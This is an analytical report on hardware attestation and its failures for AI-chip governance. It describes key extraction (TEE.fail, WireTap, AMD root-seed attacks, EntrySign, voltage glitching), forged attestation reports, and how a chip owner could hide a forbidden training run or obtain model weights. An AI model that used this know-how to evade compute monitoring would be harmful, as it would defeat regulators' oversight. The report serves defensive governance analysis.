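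Four weeks later the same universities disclosed TEE.fail, which extended the method to DDR5 memory and therefore to Intel's and AMD's newest servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Theirs again cost under $1,000, and they say a hobbyist could assemble it with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Goodin (2025) reports in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that one version fits in a briefcase. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. Goodin puts the time required at three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts it at about 15.

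On the Intel machines, Chuang and colleagues extracted the provisioning certification key, which is one step higher in the chain than the key WireTap obtained. With it they could certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report. The machine's status was "UpToDate", so a verifier that required the latest security fixes would have accepted the forgeries. The Ritual essay notes that in one demonstration they forged a report with nonsense measurements, which still passed at Intel's highest level of trust.

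The keys leaked because these servers, under a given encryption key, always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same text. Someone watching the memory traffic cannot read it but can see when a value recurs, and the pattern of recurrences while the processor signs a single report was enough to reveal the attestation key. SGX on PCs avoided this weakness by using stronger encryption, and it could also detect altered or replayed memory, but it protected at most 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up these protections to cover as much as a terabyte on servers. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption hardware, so the affected processors will remain vulnerable for as long as people use them.

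Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program running inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processor. This breaks the confidentiality the virtual machine is meant to provide, but they do not report extracting AMD's attestation key.

Chuang and colleagues defeated Nvidia's attestation without extracting an Nvidia key because, as Goodin explains, a GPU's attestation report was not tied to a particular virtual machine. They forged the Intel half of the evidence and attached a genuine report from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer. A chatbot interface and a programming tool then passed Nvidia's check while running with no protection. Revoking keys would not have stopped this, because the GPU's signature was real. A verifier would have to tie the GPU's report to the current session or notice reports from the same GPU being used for two machines.

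### Whether physical access counts

The makers did not dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that attacks using a device on the memory bus are outside the scope of its products' protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a mitigation. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel's, reduce the risk to GPUs.

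For the hospital in the example, this is a reasonable position. A large cloud company's data centre has guards, biometric locks and cameras, so an outsider would struggle to reach the right server. Intel's spokesman also told Goodin that full protection against physical attacks on memory would add significantly to the cost of ownership, and most customers would be paying for protection their cloud provider already supplies.

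The industry's marketing has been less careful. Goodin found Nvidia claiming that its technology protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and counted more than a dozen other organisations making confusing, misleading or false claims. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) objects that physical access is exactly what these enclaves are supposed to protect against. His objection is fair, since their main selling point is that customers need not trust whoever runs the machine. Intel (2026) is now more explicit in its technical paper on memory protection, where it rates confidentiality against physical attacks as "partial" and protection against replayed memory as absent, even in the stronger of its two modes.

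Vendors also sometimes fix attacks they consider outside their threat models when the fix needs only new firmware, which costs far less than a new memory controller. In December 2025 AMD released firmware against another attack that required physical access, while maintaining in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* that the attack fell outside its threat model.

Chipmakers assume that physical security will keep attackers away from the hardware. This assumption fails in governance, because the chip's owner has physical access and may be the party the rules are meant to bind. The owner controls the guards and cameras, can take a server apart openly and without hurry, and has spare machines to practise on. A state that wanted to evade an agreement could order its own data-centre operators to cooperate.

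Some blockchain networks were already in a regulator's position, because they let anyone join with a computer that presented a valid attestation, and the people who joined could profit by cheating. WireTap's researchers used a forged report to join the test version of one such network, Secret, and received the secret from which it derives its encryption keys. They also showed that an operator on another network, Crust, could forge proof of storing data, which is similar to a data centre forging proof of how it has used its chips. These were demonstrations, and the TEE.fail team used separate copies of the systems it targeted. According to the Ritual essay, every network that published a response either already restricted who could join or began to do so, rather than accepting anyone with a valid report.

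Some newer designs still rely on this hardware. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) places no trust in the companies that run the machines, but assumes that Intel's and Nvidia's hardware will enforce encryption and attestation correctly. TEE.fail had shown nine months earlier that a machine's operator could defeat these protections.

### AMD's Milan and the redesigns of 2026

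A software attack in 2026 weakened even the narrower promise. AMD's equivalent of TDX is called SEV-SNP, and Milan, the third generation of AMD's EPYC server processors, was the first to support it. Each Milan processor has a secret root seed, from which it derives a different attestation key for each firmware version. It does this by hashing the seed repeatedly:

root seed → seed for version 255 → seed for version 254 → … → seed for version 0.

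Because hashes are one-way, an attacker who breaks old firmware gets the keys for that version and earlier ones, but not later ones. AMD can then fix the flaw and raise the version number, and verifiers can require the new version. This does not protect against an attacker who extracts the root seed, which produces the keys for every version.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed from Milan processors without physical access. They took control of AMD's security processor through a flaw in its boot code, then exploited weak protection of the fuses that hold the seed. With the seed, they could forge reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD had not yet released. The attack requires full control of the server's main software and the ability to replace its firmware, both of which AMD's threat model assumes an attacker has.

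In a response that Shen and Qin reproduce, AMD said an internal expert saw no need to act on the second part of the attack because it depended on a flaw AMD had already disclosed. This answer is weak because AMD's earlier fix for that flaw worked by limiting attackers to the keys of old firmware, and an attacker with the root seed is no longer limited to those keys. In 2026, AMD also disclosed two flaws in its Trusted Platform Modules that could allow someone to falsify attestation keys. TechSpot's *AMD TPM implementation includes two high severity flaws* plays down the danger to machines exposed only to the internet because the attacker needs privileged access to the computer, but a chip's owner also has that access.

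Most proposed remedies for the physical attacks are meant to establish where the machine is and who controls it, which ordinary attestation does not cover. Daniel Genkin, who worked on both WireTap and TEE.fail, told Goodin that a user cannot tell whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement". *Proof of Cloud* (2025) links a protected virtual machine to a Trusted Platform Module whose certificate comes from the cloud provider. A separate alliance, also called Proof of Cloud, has people verify that a particular provider controls particular machines. Intel has published a standard, Platform Ownership Endorsement, that lets an operator sign a statement that it controls a given processor. When the Ritual essay appeared, Intel had not yet released the tools for using it, and AMD had announced nothing similar.

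These remedies suit a customer who trusts Google or Microsoft but wants to be sure of reaching them. They help a regulator little, because the company vouching for its care of the chips is the one being regulated. The regulator would need an endorsement from someone else, such as an inspector who had seen the machine and its seals. Intel's scheme also lets an owner reset a processor's identity, which invalidates old endorsements. This is useful after a leak, but a regulator would have to control which new identities it accepted. Otherwise, an owner could discard an identity that had attracted suspicion.

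Protecting the memory itself in hardware is a more direct defence. FlexHEG's tamper-detecting enclosure would cover the memory as well as the AI chip. Data-centre GPUs already carry their memory inside the chip package, where a cheap device attached to a memory slot cannot reach it. Extracting a key from one is therefore probably harder than extracting one from Intel's processors, as Chuang and colleagues did, but any estimate of the difficulty would be premature until skilled attackers have tried.

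### One leaked key among a million chips

Suppose a regulator governs a million AI chips, each with its own attestation key, and requires every chip to report daily that it is running approved firmware. The owner of a data centre with 10,000 of these chips wants to use all of them for a forbidden training run, and extracts the key from one of them.

If the regulator checks only that it receives 10,000 valid reports from the data centre each day, someone with one extracted key can forge all of them. An ordinary laptop can sign them in seconds. The regulator would see full compliance, although only one chip in a million had its key extracted.

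If the regulator also compares the reports with a registry of chips, the fraud fails on the first day, because one chip has reported 10,000 times and 9,999 have not reported at all. To hide the whole cluster, the owner now needs 10,000 keys. At WireTap's 45 minutes per key, one device running without a break would need 7,500 hours, or about ten months. Ten devices could do it in about a month, for less than $10,000 in equipment, while the cluster would be worth $300 million if the chips cost $30,000 each. Checking for duplicates therefore deters the owner only if extracting each key is slow, expensive or likely to destroy it.

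| Keys and checks | Secrets the owner must extract to hide 10,000 chips | Who loses access if the regulator revokes them |
|---|---|---|
| Group signatures | 1 | Possibly the whole group, if the regulator cannot isolate the key |
| A key per chip, no check for duplicates | 1 | One chip |
| A key per chip, reports matched to a registry | 10,000 | The 10,000 chips |
| A class key | 1 | All million chips |

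Real duplicate checks would be harder than this. A working server may attest many times a day to many customers, so repeated use of a key doesn't by itself prove that the key was stolen. The regulator would have to look for claims that cannot all be true, such as one chip answering from two countries at once or reporting more than 24 hours of work in a day. The parties receiving the reports would also have to pool them. If 500 companies each keep their own records, a thief can use the same key once with each of them and no company will see a duplicate.

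A check for the same key on several machines cannot catch a thief who switches off the original chip and uses its key in one other machine, because only one machine then reports with that key. A single false machine hardly matters in a large training run, but it could be enough to steal a powerful model's weights if the verifier sends them in response to a valid report.

Matching reports to a registry does not help with a class key either. Once the owner extracts the key, they can sign as any chip in the family and make each of the 10,000 chips appear to report exactly once a day. Secret had a similar weakness, because all the machines that validated its transactions held the same master key, and Chuang and colleagues obtained it by attacking a single node. Shen and Qin found that all Milan processors also share a class key, though they use it in decrypting firmware rather than for attestation.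 If a regulator's chips shared an attestation key, the regulator could end the fraud only by rejecting reports from all one million chips.

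## Flaws shared by whole families of processors

An attacker who extracts an attestation key usually gains control of one machine's identity. But a design flaw affects every processor in a family from the day it is sold, and the maker can fix it only if updates can reach the faulty part. In 2025 Google researchers disclosed that five generations of AMD processors would accept forged updates, partly because AMD had used an example key from a government standard. Spectre, disclosed in 2018, affected chips from Intel, AMD, Samsung and Qualcomm.

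### The small processor that starts first

AMD has built a security processor into its chips since 2013. According to *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021), this small ARM core starts before the main cores. It runs the secure-boot checks on its own firmware, using a public key from a flash chip on the motherboard and a hash of that key in the boot ROM. The core then prepares the main memory, loads the first code for the main cores and switches them on.

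The security processor keeps running after start-up. It derives the attestation key from secrets in the fuses and holds the keys that encrypt customers' virtual machines. On many laptops it also runs a firmware TPM, a program that does the work of a separate Trusted Platform Module. All these functions depend on one small core, and ordinary security software cannot inspect what that core is running.

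### The dispute of March 2018

On 13 March 2018 a little-known security company, CTS-Labs, announced 13 flaws in AMD products and sorted them into four groups. Masterkey let an attacker bypass the signature check and install new firmware on the security processor. Ryzenfall and Fallout were flaws in the interface that the main cores use to send requests to the security processor. Chimera affected the chipset, a separate chip that connects the processor to other components.

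An attacker needed administrator rights on the machine but no physical access. According to Trail of Bits' *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018), a successful attack could survive an operating system reinstall, block later firmware updates or brick the machine.

CTS-Labs had given AMD less than 24 hours' notice, although at least 90 days is customary. Axios' *AMD chip flaw disclosure report met with industry skepticism* (2018) reports that CTS-Labs's paper contained a disclaimer about a possible financial interest in the companies it discussed. On the same day, the investment research firm Viceroy declared AMD's shares worthless and predicted bankruptcy, but the shares closed higher. Many researchers suspected an attempt to drive the price down, and they could not check CTS-Labs's claims because it had published no technical details.

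The flaws were real, however. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy that CTS-Labs had paid to review them, confirmed that the attack code worked but saw no immediate risk to most users. It had also advised CTS-Labs to disclose the flaws through one of the emergency response teams that coordinate such reports.

AMD confirmed the findings a week later. In a statement reproduced in *AMD Confirms CTS-Labs Exploits* (Cutress, 2018), it argued that anyone with administrator rights already has unrestricted access to a computer. CTS-Labs had behaved badly, but it correctly replied that AMD had designed the security processor to keep secrets from administrators, and that AMD's own security architect had presented encrypted virtual machines as a defence against rogue administrators in the cloud.

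AMD could repair most of these flaws. It promised firmware fixes for Masterkey, Ryzenfall and Fallout within weeks, through an update to the BIOS, the firmware that starts a PC. CTS-Labs expected this to take months, because each computer manufacturer would have to test the new firmware on its own products. CTS-Labs also said that one of the Chimera backdoors was part of the chipset's circuits, so AMD would have to find a workaround or replace the hardware.

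The boot ROM of AMD's first Zen processors, Zen 1 and Zen+, contained another flaw that no update could correct. *faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) explains that anyone who can write to the motherboard's flash chip can use the flaw to run their own code on the security processor. On some machines, privileged software can write to the chip without anyone opening the case. AMD removed the flaw from later generations.

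### Making correct code fail

An attacker can also make sound code run incorrectly. Processors calculate reliably only within a certain range of supply voltage, and a very short drop can flip a bit or make the processor skip an instruction. Buhren and Krachenfels connected a $30 microcontroller to the wires through which an AMD processor sets its own voltage. They replaced AMD's public key in the flash chip with their own and lowered the voltage while the boot ROM was checking the key. The microcontroller restarted the machine after each failure until the check passed. Preparing one server for the attack took them less than four hours.

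The method worked on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3, every generation then on sale that supported encrypted virtual machines. Buhren and Krachenfels could extract the attestation keys once their own firmware was running. AMD used separate keys for each firmware version, but the boot ROM read the version number from the firmware's own header. Buhren and Krachenfels therefore obtained the root seed by labelling their firmware 255, the highest possible version. Shen and Qin later extracted the root seed from Zen 3 servers using software alone.

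Firmware updates could not stop the attack because it did not depend on a firmware bug. Buhren and Krachenfels proposed changes for future chips, such as circuits that detect voltage drops and boot code that repeats its important checks. They also suggested deriving the attestation key from a hash of the firmware instead of its version number. Forged firmware would then produce only useless keys. However, returning to an older version would also produce useless keys, and every harmless update would change the key. None of these proposals is complete, since a detector may miss some voltage patterns and electromagnetic pulses can cause similar errors.

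In 2023 Jacob and colleagues used the voltage attack against the firmware TPM. Each AMD processor has its own secret, which encrypts the TPM's data in the flash chip. With less than $200 of equipment and two to three hours' access to a computer, they could extract that secret and decrypt everything the TPM held, including the key to a disk encrypted with Microsoft's BitLocker. Repeating the attack on the same machine took only about 15 minutes, so a thief could carry out the slower first attack before a laptop reached its buyer.

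The attack also removed the TPM's limit on guessing. Jacob and colleagues estimated that a four-digit PIN would take 3.5 days to guess on a separate TPM chip, which allows one guess every ten minutes, but half a second once an attacker had the secret. For a ten-character password, the figures were 41 years and 34 minutes. Even with the secret, an attacker would need about two years to guess a 20-character password. Users could compensate for the flaw with a long password if the encryption software mixed it into the disk key. BitLocker did this, but a Linux tool that Jacob and colleagues examined did not.

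Jacob and colleagues did not expect the underlying weakness to be fixed before AMD's next processor design. But each laptop had its own secrets, so a thief had to attack each one individually.

### EntrySign and the published key

Microcode is a layer of instructions inside a processor that determines how it carries out a program's instructions. AMD corrects some design errors with microcode patches, which the machine loads each time it starts. A patch comes with a public key and a signature, which the processor checks much as a boot ROM checks firmware.

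This check needs a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs that give the same output. AMD used a different kind of function, AES-CMAC, which is meant for two parties who share a secret key and want to detect tampering by outsiders. It divides a message into blocks and processes them one after another:

new value = encrypt(old value ⊕ next block)

Here ⊕ combines two strings of bits, and applying it twice with the same string cancels out. Anyone with the encryption key can compute the running value and reverse the encryption. A forger can therefore write a malicious message whose running value is r, take the value v that the genuine message had at the same point, and insert the block decrypt(v) ⊕ r. The running value then becomes v, and the rest of the genuine message can follow unchanged.

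For example, suppose the rule is to add the next digit of the message to a running value, multiply by a secret key of 3, and keep the last digit of the result. Starting from 0, the genuine message 4, 1, 7 gives 2, then 9, then 8. A forged message that begins with 5, 9 gives 5, then 2. A forger who knows the key can work out that a final digit of 4 then gives 8, the same result as the genuine message.

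Google's researchers called the flaw EntrySign. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes their explanation. Every processor has to compute the same value for the same patch, so they all need the same key, and extracting this class key from one chip exposes the whole family. The researchers expected that someone would eventually read such a key from a chip with an electron microscope or infer it from the chip's power use.

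AMD made it much easier to forge patches for its processors by using a published key. The key in an old Zen 1 processor was the example key from the US standard that defines CMAC, and AMD kept using it until at least Zen 4. With that key, the researchers forged public keys that processors accepted as AMD's. They also built a malicious patch that had the same CMAC value as a genuine one, so AMD's existing signature was valid for both.

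*EntrySign* (Nspace and spq, 2025), a conference talk by two of the people who worked on the attack, describes how to run arbitrary microcode on all AMD processors from Zen to Zen 5. This let them change what the processor's basic instructions did. An attacker needs high privileges on the machine, which a cloud operator has, but no physical access.

Google told AMD about the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD sent a confidential fix to its customers on 17 December. In January 2025 the computer maker ASUS mentioned the fix on a public download page, apparently by accident. It removed the text within about a day, but people were already discussing how to extract the patch. Google and AMD announced the flaw on 3 February, and Google released the details and a tool for writing microcode on 5 March.

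AMD could repair EntrySign because updates can change the checking routine. The fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function, and new firmware for the security processor installs it before the main cores can load a forged patch. But the fix has to arrive in a BIOS update from each computer's maker. The Ubuntu Linux team's *EntrySign* (April 2026) explains that the operating system cannot deliver the whole repair by itself.

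Machines without the BIOS update also cannot check the new kind of signature, so they cannot load AMD's newer microcode. Updated Linux systems detect this and use the last compatible release, from October 2025. Owners who never install the BIOS update therefore miss later microcode fixes for unrelated flaws as well.

Kollenda's *The Angry Path to Zen* presents tools for studying AMD processors by loading custom microcode into unrepaired machines. The owner of a governed chip could likewise choose to leave it unrepaired. AMD includes the microcode version in its attestation reports, so a regulator could refuse reports from old versions. This would work only while the attestation key was safe, which is no longer true of Zen 3 servers.

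### Traces of discarded work

Meltdown and Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploited a technique that makes processors fast and did not involve signatures or keys. Fetching data from main memory can take several hundred processor cycles. Instead of waiting, a processor runs the instructions it will probably need and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. Designers had assumed that discarding the results made wrong predictions harmless.

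However, the discarded work still changes the cache, a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. Suppose a discarded instruction reads a secret byte with the value 84, and the next one uses that value to choose which of 256 pages of memory to read. The processor discards both results, but the data it read from page 84 stays in the cache. An attacker can then time a read from each page and learn the byte's value, because the read from page 84 is faster than the rest.

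Meltdown uses this trace to read the memory of the kernel, the operating system's protected core. When an ordinary program requests a forbidden byte, vulnerable processors fetch and use the byte before they finish checking the program's permission. In *Meltdown*, Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) read memory at up to 503 kilobytes per second with 0.02 per cent errors, fast enough to copy eight gigabytes in less than five hours. They recovered passwords saved in a browser, and could read other customers' data on cheap hosting services where customers share a kernel.

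Spectre makes another program leak its own secrets. Many programs check that a requested position lies within a list before reading from it. An attacker makes valid requests until the processor predicts that the check will succeed, then requests a position far outside the list. The processor reads the secret at that position while it is still fetching the list's length. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, showed that even JavaScript in a web page could read the memory of the browser running it.

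Lipp and colleagues demonstrated Meltdown on Intel processors and traced the vulnerable designs back to at least 2010. They could not reproduce it on AMD or ARM chips, though they warned that a faster version of their attack might succeed. Kocher and colleagues demonstrated Spectre more widely, on chips from Intel, AMD, Samsung and Qualcomm. These companies had each adopted the same optimisation because it made processors faster, whereas Infineon's customers in the ROCA case had shared a faulty component. A buyer who mixed Intel and AMD servers in 2018 would have had some protection against Meltdown but none against Spectre.

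Later attacks on protected virtual machines also exploit shared parts of the processor. The security blog Unmitigated Risk describes two from 2026 that are related to Spectre but aren't variants of it. TDXRay tracks which parts of the cache a virtual machine uses under Intel's TDX. Its developers reconstructed users' prompts to a language model word for word, because the program that splits text into units for the model looks up each unit in a different place. StackWarp affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 and lets a hostile server operator alter the stack pointer, which a program inside a protected virtual machine uses to find its working data.

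### What the fixes cost

The main repair for Meltdown was a change to operating systems. They had kept the kernel's memory mapped into every program's address space to make switching between program and kernel faster. They now unmap almost all of that memory while a program runs, which leaves little for Meltdown to read. Spectre needed several repairs. Developers added checks to vulnerable programs, and Intel issued microcode with new instructions that software could use to control prediction.

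Prout, Arcand and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown*, tested the fixes on Intel servers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These are their results for the standard Linux kernel with all the fixes they tested:

| Task | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Opening network connections | 15% |
| Opening network connections through the laboratory's own firewall | 21% |
| Writing to a local disk, one byte at a time | 50% |
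| Writing to shared network storage, one byte at a time | 33% |
| Processing images in Matlab | 21% |
| Training a small neural network | 16% |

The network and disk tests were deliberately close to the worst case, because they switch constantly between program and kernel. The slowdown in the last two rows is more surprising. Most of it came from the microcode and remained when Prout and colleagues turned off every software fix. An owner who needed a new BIOS for another reason had to accept that slowdown too.

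In *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, Behrens (2022) compared how much the fixes slowed successive generations of processors. On tests that use the kernel heavily, the slowdown fell from more than 30 per cent to less than 3 per cent, mainly because newer chips no longer needed the fixes that slowed them most. For JavaScript in a browser it stayed at about 20 per cent, because even the newest processors were still vulnerable to the attacks those fixes prevent. Behrens found no significant slowdown in a few compute-heavy programs, whereas Prout and colleagues, who had tested early microcode on a single processor model, did find one.

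Randal (2023) draws a similar distinction in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*. Flaws like Meltdown have proved manageable, but those like Spectre have been much harder to fix, and the commonly used fixes together cover only a small subset of the variants. Makers can correct the late permission checks behind Meltdown with little loss of speed. Spectre exploits the traces left by wrong predictions, which are much harder to remove because prediction is useful only when the processor acts before it knows the answer.

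### How long a flaw lasts

The table sorts these flaws by the kind of repair that works on machines already in use. Some need more than one kind.

| Repair | Flaws | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system or application software | Meltdown; parts of Spectre | Slower machines, and for Spectre many separate corrections |
| Microcode or other firmware | Masterkey, Ryzenfall and Fallout; EntrySign; parts of Spectre | Each computer maker must issue the update and each owner must install it |
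| New silicon only | The Zen 1 boot ROM flaw; voltage attacks on Zen 1 to Zen 3; the weak memory encryption behind TEE.fail; fuse keys that someone has extracted | Old chips stay vulnerable until their owners retire them |

Unmitigated Risk reports that in March 2026 the researcher Mark Ermolov announced that he had extracted a fuse key that protects the other root secrets in Intel's Gemini Lake, a low-power chip for consumer devices. Intel cannot change fuses in chips it has sold. Nobody has demonstrated the same attack on Intel's current server processors.

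How long an unrepairable flaw survives depends mostly on how long people keep their devices. Suppose each device lasts ten years, sales are steady, and every device in use has the flaw. If the maker starts selling corrected chips two years after the flaw is discovered, the vulnerable share falls by ten percentage points a year from then on. Half the devices are still vulnerable seven years after the discovery, and the last vulnerable one goes out of use after twelve.

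Devices last for different lengths of time. If they last ten years on average and owners retire them at random, the share still vulnerable t years after corrected chips go on sale is e^(−t/10), or 61 per cent after five years, 37 per cent after ten and 14 per cent after twenty.

Rapid growth makes the share of flawed chips fall faster. If the number of AI chips in use doubled every year, flawed chips would make up only an eighth of the total three years after the correction, even if nobody retired any. But a regulator would also have to worry about the absolute number, which growth doesn't reduce. A million flawed chips would easily be enough for a large cluster. Data centres may replace their chips well before ten years are up, but they can sell the old ones, and a buyer who wanted to escape the rules might pay extra for chips with a known flaw.

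### Who gains when flaws are cheaper to find

CTS-Labs said that six researchers found the 13 flaws it reported in six months, or about three months of one person's work per flaw. Trail of Bits attributed the flaws to simple programming errors, unclear security boundaries and too little testing, whereas Spectre and Meltdown had required new research. AI systems that search code make errors easier to find, starting with the simple kind, for both chipmakers and attackers.

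Chipmakers have the source code and circuit designs, which outsiders must reconstruct, and they can still correct the boot ROM before a product goes on sale. Searching for flaws at that stage could prevent those that are impossible to repair later. It might also catch a mistake like the one behind EntrySign, since a reviewer only had to recognise a published key or ask why AMD was using CMAC as a hash function.

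Once processors have been sold, faster discovery of flaws is likely to help attackers first. AMD took 83 days to send its customers a fix for EntrySign, and 16 months later Ubuntu still had to provide for computers without it. Finding flaws faster doesn't shorten each computer maker's testing or make owners more likely to install the fix. Once a fix is released, attackers can also locate the flaw by comparing the old firmware with the new, and AI could speed up that comparison too. If the flaw is in the silicon, attackers can use it immediately, while the chipmaker can correct it only in the next generation of chips.

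## Theft of master keys from manufacturers

A thief who copies a manufacturer's secret keys can impersonate the manufacturer to other people's devices and servers without finding a flaw in the chip. In October 2026 the wallet maker Keystone lost a key that it had written into every device, and announced that it would destroy 18,835 unsold units because it could not replace the key inside them. The main proposal for protecting signing and authorisation keys is to divide control among several holders. This makes theft very unlikely if the holders' failures are unrelated, but it can let one holder block a repair.

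### How copies of a key arise

The safest way to give a chip a private key is to have the chip generate the key and never release it. *A Comprehensive Framework for Building Highly Secure, Network-Connected Devices* (2025) describes a basic process in which a random number generator creates the private key and an algorithm derives the public key from it. The private key goes into a protected part of the chip, and the factory writes a signed certificate for the public key into write-once memory.

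Factories also generate keys outside the chip, as the manufacturer of Estonia's identity cards sometimes did. They may do this to save time on the production line or because someone else needs a copy of the key. They usually create the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer that creates and uses keys without releasing them in readable form. Production equipment then injects the key into the chip. *Automotive HSMs* (Medam and Bruce, 2026) describes chipmakers injecting root keys while testing or personalising car chips, with customers adding their own keys later. Several companies can therefore handle the secrets of one device.

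Each step can leave a copy of the key. The security module needs a backup, and the injection equipment holds the key at least briefly. The manufacturer may keep a copy and send another to the customer, who stores it in a database. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) considers a dishonest test facility that copies a chip's identity during registration and uses it to register a counterfeit. The paper proposes deriving the identity from tiny physical variations in the silicon, which a counterfeiter cannot reproduce, and encrypting the registration messages.

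Firmware signing keys never have to enter a device, but engineers need them for every release. Unless a company does all its signing inside a security module, copies can easily end up on build servers and developers' computers.

### SIM cards and login tokens

Each SIM card contains its own 128-bit key, which identifies the subscriber and helps to encrypt calls. The mobile network needs a copy of this key to recognise the card (The Register, 2015), so the personalisation centre that writes keys into blank cards has to share them with the network.

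*The Great SIM Heist* (Scahill and Begley, 2015), published by The Intercept, reported that American and British spies had stolen keys from Gemalto, the world's largest maker of SIM cards. The article drew on secret documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, which described the collection of millions of keys in three months of 2010. In one slide, the British agency GCHQ said it believed it had Gemalto's "entire network". GCHQ's *PCS Harvesting at Scale* describes a simpler method, collecting keys in transit between personalisation centres and mobile operators. These organisations often sent keys by email or ordinary file transfer, with encryption that GCHQ could break or occasionally with none.

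Gemalto (2015) responded six days after the story appeared, conceding that an operation by the two agencies had "probably happened" and linking it to two sophisticated attacks it had detected in 2010. But it said the intruders had reached only its office networks, which did not hold SIM keys, and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. Some of its best evidence came from the leaked documents. Only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges counted in them came from SIM suppliers, and Gemalto had never sold cards to four of the 12 operators listed. Those four included the Somali operator that had reportedly lost 300,000 keys.

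Gemalto's finding that its inner network had not been breached was less convincing, because it had spent less than a week looking for traces of a skilled intrusion almost five years old. It also understated the risk when it said that stolen keys would expose only calls on old 2G networks. 3G and 4G phones also derive their encryption keys from a secret in the SIM, and a thief who had that secret and the operator's own settings could decrypt recorded traffic.

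Gemalto and GCHQ did agree that the weak point was the transfer of keys to operators. Gemalto confirmed that it had exchanged keys with Pakistani operators through a secure system, and GCHQ's documents recorded that it had failed to intercept those keys. Giving each card its own key does not help when the keys for a whole shipment travel in one badly encrypted file.

The American company RSA sold SecurID, a small token that displays a new login code every minute. The token calculates the code from the time and a secret seed. The customer's server checks the code using its own copy of the seed, and RSA kept copies too. In March 2011 RSA disclosed that intruders had stolen information about SecurID. They had got in after an employee opened an attachment to a fraudulent email. RSA did not say whether the stolen information included seeds, but former employees said ten years later that it did.

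In June 2011 RSA confirmed that attackers had used the stolen information against the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, and offered to replace tokens for many of its customers. About 40 million tokens were in use. Lockheed said it had stopped the attack before losing any customer or employee data.

### Leaked keys for PCs and eSIMs

In 2023 a criminal group broke into the Taiwanese computer maker MSI and published stolen files after demanding a ransom. Among the files, the security company Binarly found firmware signing keys for 57 MSI products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 116. Intel pointed out that MSI had generated the Boot Guard keys and that they were not Intel's own signing keys. Boot Guard checks the first firmware a PC runs against a key whose hash the computer maker has fixed in fuses. Because the hash is fixed, MSI could change how it signed later products but could not make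 machines already sold reject the stolen Boot Guard keys.

Binarly disclosed a more careless failure, PKfail, in 2024. A PC's platform key controls which other keys its Secure Boot system trusts. The firmware supplier AMI had given computer makers a sample platform key labelled "DO NOT TRUST", expecting them to replace it, but Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel and Supermicro shipped products that still used it. Someone had posted the private half of the key, protected by a four-character password, in a public code repository. Binarly found similar test keys in hundreds of models. Manufacturers could repair PKfail with a firmware update because PCs keep the platform key in rewritable memory, whereas the Boot Guard hashes are permanent.

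The British company Kigen makes software for eSIMs, chips that replace removable SIM cards by downloading phone subscriptions. In 2025 the Polish laboratory Security Explorations extracted the private key for an industry certificate from a Kigen chip in its possession, without breaking into the manufacturer. Operators' servers accepted the certificate as proof of a genuine chip, so the researchers could download subscriptions from several operators in readable form, including their secret keys. They also copied an Orange Poland subscription to a second chip, which then received calls and messages meant for the first.

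Kigen released a fix and emphasised that an attacker needed physical access to a chip and publicly known test keys. Security Explorations thought an attack over the air might also be possible. Even if Kigen was right, one stolen identity was useful far beyond its own chip because operators would give their secrets to any certified chip.

### Keystone's single key

Keystone makes hardware wallets, small devices that hold the private keys to their owners' cryptocurrency. A buyer needs to know that a new wallet is genuine, because a counterfeit could send its maker everything stored on it. The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026) describes the online check that Keystone offered for this purpose. Keystone's website showed a pattern containing an encrypted code. The owner scanned it with the wallet, which decrypted the code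 with its stored key and displayed the result. The owner then typed the result into the website, and a correct answer showed that the wallet had the key.

Keystone wrote the same authentication key, called a class key, into every device, so a wallet's answer to an authentication check does not show which wallet the owner is holding. One copy of the key was enough to make any number of counterfeits pass.

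Keystone says the attacker exploited a flaw in a third-party data-monitoring tool on its website, gained wider access, and obtained the key and customers' details, all without having to open a wallet. Keystone has not said where it kept the key. It could have given each wallet its own private key and designed the check so that the website needed only public keys. A thief who broke into the website would then have found nothing that could make a counterfeit wallet pass the check.

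Keystone detected the intrusion and blocked the attacker on 20 October. On 24 October, about 18 hours after a customer reported a fraudulent call, it told customers that someone had obtained shipping information (Harrison, 2026, *Keystone to destroy almost 19,000 wallets after device key leak*). It disclosed the theft of the authentication key on 26 October and suspended shipping until it could build devices with a new key.

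Keystone could not put the new key into existing wallets. Each wallet keeps its key in memory that the factory can write only once, and the firmware rejects a second key. This protects the key from tampering after the wallet leaves the factory, but it also means a stolen key cannot be replaced. Keystone decided to destroy its 18,835 unsold units. Destroying the same number of AI chips at $30,000 each would cost about $565 million.

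The damage was limited because the key had only one use. Wallets did not use it to create the recovery phrases that restore a wallet, derive owners' private keys or sign transactions. The thief therefore could not use it to take money from genuine wallets, and Keystone has reported no counterfeits or thefts of cryptocurrency. If the same key had also approved firmware, the thief could have tried to install malicious software on wallets that people already owned.

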